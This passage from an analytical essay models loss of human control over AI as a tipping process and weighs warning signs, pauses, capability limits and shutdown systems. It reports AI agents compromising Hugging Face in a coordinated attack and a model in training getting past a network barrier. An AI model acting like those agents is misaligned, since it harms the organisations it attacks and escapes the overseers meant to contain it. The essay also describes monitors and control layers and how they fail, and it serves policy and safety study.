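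In the oversight model, if need grows at 1.2 a year for three more years and then stops, a society with a buffer below 0.09 is already on course to tip, even though the threshold once need stops growing is a shortfall of 1. If five years of growth remain, the society needs a buffer of at least 0.85 to avoid tipping.

In a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, this method compared favourably with fixed thresholds. But it requires the system's equation, its present state and the future course of the forcing. Nobody has an equation for AI oversight or a reliable forecast of how fast the need for it will grow. Still, the method shows that measuring today's oversight cannot establish whether it is sufficient, because that depends on how much more the need for it will grow.

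### False alarms and missed alarms

Lakes provide some of the best evidence that warning signals can work outside computer simulations. In an experiment that altered a lake's food web, variance and autocorrelation rose more than a year before the lake completed its shift, according to Krueger and colleagues. In another experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the indicators crossed preset limits, and a developing bloom of potentially toxic bacteria reversed. The researchers in these experiments were changing the lakes themselves, so they knew what kind of shift to look for. In five well-documented natural shifts, indicators often gave a warning, sometimes years ahead, but they agreed poorly with one another.

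Boettiger and Hastings measured how often such signals are wrong in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They fitted two equations to each of three data sets, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a fold. They then simulated each equation 500 times and checked whether they could tell the two groups of simulations apart by a rising trend in variance.

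| Data set | Data points | Approaching folds caught, with 5% false alarms | False alarms, with 90% of folds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population under growing pressure | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the alarm went off about as often in stable systems as in those approaching a fold. Comparing how well the two equations fitted the data worked better, detecting 61, 34 and 100 per cent of approaching folds at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate. These detection rates are a best case, because the test assumed that any danger came from a gradual approach to a fold.

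Suppose one society in ten is approaching a fold, and the alarm performs as well as it did for the simulated population. At the strict setting, just over a third of alarms are genuine. If there is no alarm, the probability of an approaching fold falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent, which is little reassurance. At the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in six is genuine. That might justify a minor precaution, such as an extra inspection, but hardly a major one.

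### What could be measured for AI

Nobody can measure the shortfall g directly, so a warning system would have to use substitutes. Four candidates have a fairly clear connection to the model.

| Measure | Kind of tipping it bears on | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an incident to its detection and repair | Mainly bifurcation-induced, since recovery slows near a fold. Also noise-induced, since it shows how quickly people could respond to a shock | A few cases from 2026, mostly reported by the companies involved |
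| Backlog of AI systems that nobody has evaluated | Rate-induced | Scattered disclosures, but apparently no full public count |
| Age of safety tests relative to the models tested | Rate-induced | Many release dates are public, but someone would have to compile them |
| People's performance when AI is withdrawn | Bifurcation-induced | Separate studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but apparently no repeated tests of people who oversee advanced AI |

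**Detection and repair times** can look shorter than they are, because an incident enters the record only after someone finds it. In mid-July 2026, the record would have included Hugging Face's quick detection of its intruders, but not Anthropic's April breach, which nobody had yet noticed. The record of the most recent period always lacks its slowest detections, so a slowdown could stay hidden for months.

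Organisations could avoid this bias by planting harmless faults at known times and recording how long staff take to find and fix them. This would measure recovery directly, without waiting for random incidents. If drills of the same difficulty took twice as long as two years earlier, that would be worrying even without statistics on variance. Success in small drills would still not show how large a shock the organisation could survive.

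**A growing backlog** of unevaluated models is worrying even if it grows slowly, as the slow passage at r = 1.2 showed. A constant backlog may be harmless. Counting the models could mislead, because one unevaluated frontier model matters more than a hundred small ones.

**The age of tests**, like the institutional delays described earlier, is more informative when measured in doublings of AI capability than in months. But age is a poor guide to quality, because an old test may still be good and a model may easily recognise a new one as a test.

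**Performance without AI** seems the most promising of the four for detecting slow erosion, because it measures part of the erosion directly rather than through its effect on fluctuations. The endoscopy study mentioned earlier found a clear decline within months, whereas detecting an equivalent change through variance could take decades. Regular tests of evaluators and incident responders without AI would be fairly cheap and would show how much skill remains, but not how much skill society can lose before reaching a critical level.

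None of these measures shows how strong the shocks are. For noise-induced tipping, researchers would also need to know how serious the worst near misses were and how many organisations depend on the same models, because failures they share can combine into a larger shock.

### Why incident reports cannot support the tests

Counts from AI incident databases may be too few to measure the fluctuations that the statistics require. Four years of quarterly counts give 16 data points, as many as in the water-flea experiment, where the variance test did no better than chance.

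The reports also change for reasons unrelated to control. Suppose that incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, and that a new law raises the share that companies report from 20 to 40 per cent. Both the average count and its variance double. Reports can also prompt further reports, as when Anthropic reviewed its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed the July breach. Such clusters make the counts in neighbouring months more alike, which raises the autocorrelation. Variance and autocorrelation, the two signals that Ditlevsen and Johnsen require, could therefore both rise while society's control over AI remained as stable as before.

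Analysts could correct for some of this if they knew how reporting had changed. But the AI systems, their users and the people watching them are all different from those of four years ago, and the statistical tests need a system that stays much the same for long enough to reveal how it fluctuates.

The size of incidents might be a better warning sign than their number. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, its load shifts to the others. If the fibres differ moderately in strength, the bursts of breakage get larger as collapse approaches. If the fibres are all alike, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without this warning. Organisations that depend on the same few AI models may resemble identical fibres, in which case a run of small incidents would not mean that collapse is far off. This is only an analogy, and Krueger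 and colleagues warn against applying results from one field to another without checking the assumptions.

### An open question about accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh leaves open which early warning signals might show that a society is approaching the point where negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The nearest equivalent to that point in the oversight model is the fold, where the recovery rate reaches zero. In principle, then, a warning sign would be society recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

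But this is not enough in her own scenario, where slower recovery might reveal the years of erosion but couldn't predict the cyberattack that follows them. In the version with m = 0.25, small deviations were still halving every eight months when the attack came, so anyone waiting for recovery to stop altogether would have waited too long.

Kasirzadeh also calls for models of these feedbacks, which researchers would check against history and controlled experiments. The history would have to include institutions that came under similar strain and recovered. Otherwise, researchers would repeat the mistake Boettiger and Hastings describe by learning what institutions look like before they collapse but not how often healthy ones look the same.

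## What each route implies for preventing loss of control

In the oversight model, each route out of the controlled state calls for a different kind of protection.

| Route | What protects the controlled state | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation-induced | Keeping m above its critical level | Limits on capability or reliance, and inspectors who keep their skills |
| Noise-induced | A larger buffer, weaker or less correlated shocks, faster repair | Spare staff, a variety of suppliers, tested ways to shut systems down |
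| Rate-induced | Keeping r below m | Slower development or faster institutions |

A remedy for one route can fail against another. A larger buffer is the natural protection against shocks, but it does little against erosion. If m has fallen to −0.2 and need is constant, a society with a buffer of 1 has about 6.1 model years before the shortfall runs away. Doubling the buffer adds less than half a year, because institutions trim a large surplus. Slower growth helps against ordinary shocks by leaving a larger buffer, but even halting growth completely would not save a society from a single shock larger than 2.

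A capability limit may offer no protection if AI reaches it too quickly. In the earlier example, institutions could keep up with a rise of 3 units in need over three years, but not within one year. If a government had set its limit at that level, the faster rise would have led to loss of control without anyone exceeding it. Only a limit below 2 units would be safe at any speed. A speed limit, in turn, can stop being safe as m erodes. Growth of 0.5 a year is sustainable while m is 1, but not once m falls below 0.5.

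### The rescue window

In the earlier run with m = 1 and need growing at 1.2 a year, the shortfall starts at −1 and runs away after about 6.1 years. The table shows how late people can cut the growth rate in that run and still keep control.

| Growth in need after the cut | Latest time for the cut (model years) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | never enough |
| 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 5.1 |

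Cutting the rate to r works only if the shortfall is still below √(1 − r). For a cut to r = 0.5, this threshold is 0.71, which the shortfall reaches after about 4.8 years. After a cut to r = 1.1, need still outgrows institutions, so there is no safe region to return to.

Halting AI completely instead of slowing its growth to 0.5 gives only about four more months to act. A cut of a quarter in year 3 succeeds, while a full halt in year 5.2 fails. Acting early therefore matters more than halting completely, as long as the cut brings growth below the critical rate. Faster institutions would work just as well, because only the difference between r and m matters. But a government can probably stop a training run sooner than it can train inspectors.

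A mild cut would still be enough in year 3, but the shortfall is then only 0.09 and the trouble is not yet obvious. An official who waits until it is obvious in year 5 has about seven weeks left in which a full halt would be enough on its own. After that, people would also have to withdraw AI systems already in use, removing at least 0.67 units of need in year 5.5 and at least 2.5 in year 5.8.

Mathematicians have begun to work out how to prevent this kind of tipping with the least effort. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, use an equation equivalent to the oversight model and minimize the square of the effort, added up over time. Applying half the effort for twice as long halves that total, which is another reason to start early. However, they chose squares for simplicity, and their method works only if the disturbance is known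 in advance.

Intervening earlier isn't always better. Nishikawa and Ott (2014), in *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point*, studied a system that is certain to leave its stable state and could end up in either of two others. A small push could steer it to the better one, but for some noise levels the push worked best some time after the system had passed the critical level, because noise could undo an earlier push during the passage. This is a special case in which the boundary between the two outcomes is finely tangled and an accurate model of the system is available. The push also only influences which state the system enters next, whereas the rescue window is about keeping it in its present state.

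### Crossing a critical level and coming back

As the earlier example of a regulator suspended during a war showed, a society that passes a critical level can still avoid tipping if it returns in time. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how long it has. If R is the furthest that conditions go beyond the critical level, and t is the time they spend beyond it, the system survives when

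d·R·t² ≤ 16

The constant d depends on the system. It is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the critical level, measured just before that level. In the oversight model with constant need, the recovery rate is 2√m and the distance is m, so d = 4 and the condition becomes

R·t² ≤ 4

If m falls to −0.01 at its lowest, it can stay below zero for up to 20 years. The limit is 10 years if the lowest value is −0.04 and 4 years if it is −0.25. Doubling the time beyond the critical level therefore cuts the permitted depth to a quarter.

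The oversight model shows where the limit comes from. Let u be the time since m was at its lowest, and let m follow the parabola −R + (4R/t²)u², which is below zero for a time t. The shortfall then obeys

dg/du = g² + R − (4R/t²)u²

When R·t² = 4, the straight line g = Ru solves this equation. The system crosses from buffer to shortfall and then stays balanced on the returning threshold. It falls back into the valley if the dip is shallower or shorter, and escapes if the dip is deeper or longer.

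Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The critical reflectivity is about 0.53. The monsoon survived when reflectivity peaked 0.02 above this level and stayed above it for 11 time units, but shut down when the peak was 0.03 above it and the overshoot lasted 13.3 time units.

The law also applies to speed, because growth in need reduces m − r just as erosion does. Growth that rises smoothly to a peak of 1.2 and then falls can exceed the critical rate of 1 for about 4.5 years.

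When one system tips, it can also cause an overshoot in another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) considers a slow system that tips and temporarily pushes a faster one past its critical level. In the paper's examples, the faster system recovers if the connection is weak enough. By analogy, an evaluator that depends only loosely on a failing government agency might survive the agency's collapse.

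These results don't show that society can safely rely on AI too much for a few years. The formula assumes that conditions change slowly and pass the critical level only slightly, and with random disturbances a system can tip without passing it at all. The formula also can't be applied to reliance on AI because people don't know where the critical level is and can't turn back on schedule.

### When reversing too quickly causes the failure

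If people reverse a forcing too quickly, they can cause the failure they were trying to prevent. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call this *return tipping*. Suppose a forcing has shifted the valley to the right and the ball has followed. The ball will follow the valley back if people reverse the forcing slowly, but if they reverse it quickly, the ridge on the right may pass the ball before the ball has moved far, and the ball then rolls away.

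In their 2023 survey of rate-induced tipping, Ritchie and colleagues found that increasing the speed of a change can either cause or prevent tipping. They pushed a simple system slightly past its critical level and back at different speeds. At very low speeds, the system tipped because it spent too long past the critical level. At somewhat higher speeds, it did not tip. At still higher speeds, it tipped again because it couldn't follow its moving equilibrium, and at the highest speeds it did not tip because the change was over before it could react.

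The oversight model cannot show return tipping. Its only tipping threshold is where there is too little oversight, so if the need for oversight suddenly falls, institutions trim the surplus.

The danger might instead lie in the services that depend on AI, though the following example is conjecture. Suppose the same equation described hospitals, with g as the human work they need minus the work their staff can do, and withdrawing AI added 3 units of human work. Staff could keep up if the withdrawal were spread evenly over three years, but if it happened overnight, a hospital with a buffer of 1 would be short by 2 and its remaining staff would be overwhelmed. A government facing failing hospitals might then rush to restore the AI systems, with fewer checks than before and no credible threat to remove them again, leaving control over AI weaker than it was before the withdrawal.

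No evidence shows that this would happen. In both models of skill loss described earlier, people start to regain their skills when they stop using AI, and stopping sooner is better. But neither model includes the work that someone still has to do in the meantime. The conjecture is a poor reason to leave a dangerous AI system running, because a system that is attacking its overseers may do more harm in a week than its removal would. It better supports keeping services able to run without AI and practising the withdrawal of AI from one service at a time.

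### Limits on capability

Policies that set a capability limit mainly address bifurcation-induced tipping. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability. Its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites early evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra the next month, so the level triggers safeguards rather than capping capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The new version may well be better, but a limit is weaker if the company it binds can revise it as a model approaches it.

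Anthropic loosened its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, this removes the limit under the conditions where need is likely to grow fastest.

A shared ceiling would avoid that problem. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers stay below a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score, so he wants to combine several measures.

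Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legal thresholds too, and sets out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds.

Such a rule could also prevent rate-induced tipping, because development would have to wait for oversight. Suppose a regulator stopped AI development whenever the buffer fell to 0.5 and let it resume when the buffer recovered. With m = 1, need could grow by only 0.75 a year on average, however fast developers wanted to go, and institutions could keep up indefinitely. A shock larger than 1.5 would still tip the society, and the regulator would have to measure the buffer, which nobody can do yet.

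### Pauses, monitoring and audits

The training pauses of 2026 mainly addressed shocks. OpenAI's second pause began after a model in training got past a network barrier on 20 September. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. If AI capability doubles every four months, 11 days is about a tenth of a doubling period, so the pause gave engineers time for repairs but hardly changed the overall pace.

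Its more lasting result may be faster recovery. OpenAI has built a central control system, called Control Room, that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to frontier research models until it works again. In July, OpenAI took its first containment measures nine days after its agents began to compromise Hugging Face. Most of that delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening, and a faster switch does not help until a person or an automated system triggers it. OpenAI therefore uses another model to monitor each frontier model in training, and says that this monitor caught the September breach. Control Room also cannot stop a copy running outside OpenAI's own computers.

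OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. Layers add to the buffer only if they fail independently, but a method that defeats one layer might help to defeat the next. Similarly, seven hundred agents joined the July attack partly because they shared what they learned.

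The White House accord of September 2026 also deals mainly with shocks. It is voluntary and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Auditors could also raise m by finding weaknesses that company staff would miss. None of the agreed milestones limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance.

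### Proposals to slow development

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control AI, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

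Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, calling for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is almost exactly the remedy for rate-induced tipping. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on the same day.

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that the company plans to move more than 100 others. In the tipping model, the delay lowers r for a while and the transfers raise m. A complete six-week halt in year 2 of the rescue example would postpone the runaway by about seven months but not prevent it. Anthropic's delay is less than a complete halt because smaller-scale research continues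 and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei also wants a law that stops developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Suppose a new frontier model appears every four months, need is growing at 1.2 a year, and the wait delays all later progress by its full length. A 14-day wait cuts that growth to about 1.08, which is never enough. A 60-day wait cuts it to 0.8, which works if it starts within 4.3 years. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

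In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He writes that Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85, when the driver should stop.

Häggström's canyon comparison assumes a different route from Amodei's. The canyon is like a critical level, and a car that keeps going will fall in at any speed. Slowing down helps only if it gives the driver time to see the edge and brake. Amodei argues that safety work can catch up if AI advances more slowly. If Häggström is right about the danger, a fixed ceiling makes more sense than even a 90-day wait, which would be too weak. A slower pace could be enough if Amodei is right, but 14 days is probably still too short.

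According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that keeping control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he knows no good way to choose or enforce one.

### Objections to slowing down

**Competitors might not slow down.** Amodei himself worries that stopping would hand the technology to authoritarian states, and a developer that slows alone may lose its influence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the Americans. If American companies released models later, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

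These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China, but not that it could do so indefinitely. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones kept their present pace, the world's most capable AI would stop improving for only six or seven months. Delaying releases alone would not slow development, as ChinaTalk points out, and developers would still need to oversee their most capable models internally.

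Competition can also be a reason to doubt companies that call for restraint. Amodei hopes that a leading developer with good safety practices will push others to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that such a company also pushes others to go faster, which does more harm than good if its safety practices are inadequate. In the model, the strategy helps only if it raises m more than it raises r.

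**Slowing down delays the benefits.** Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine, a delay means that some people will die who could have been saved, and they are just as real as the people whom caution might save. The rescue window partly answers this objection. If need is outgrowing institutions, slowing by a quarter in year 3 avoids a full halt in year 5, so an early slowdown may delay the benefits less in the end. But an early slowdown leaves a thin buffer against shocks, and if institutions could have kept up anyway, it would have gained very little. Nobody has measured the critical rate, so it is hard to say which case we are in.

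Progress might surge after a pause, because chips and ideas could accumulate during it and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Suppose people halt AI for two years, starting in year 3 of the rescue example, and then let growth resume at 1.2 a year.

| Lost progress that returns at once | Shortfall at the end of the pause | Runaway (model year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.96 | 11.0 |
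| Half | 0.24 | 7.4 |
| All | 1.44 | 5.7 |
| No pause | – | 6.1 |

If all the lost progress returns at once, the pause makes matters worse. Institutions add only about 1.0 units of oversight during the two-year pause, because they slow down as their buffer recovers. Without the pause, they would have stayed under pressure and added about 1.6. If they built at full speed throughout the pause, they would add 2 units, and the shortfall after the surge would be 0.49, well below the threshold for a full halt.

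A pause should therefore come with a plan to build oversight and then resume development gradually. Amodei agrees about oversight. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve monitoring, alignment, testing and their understanding of how models work internally. A gradual return would be harder to arrange, because the developers with the most unused chips would gain the most from ending the pause quickly.
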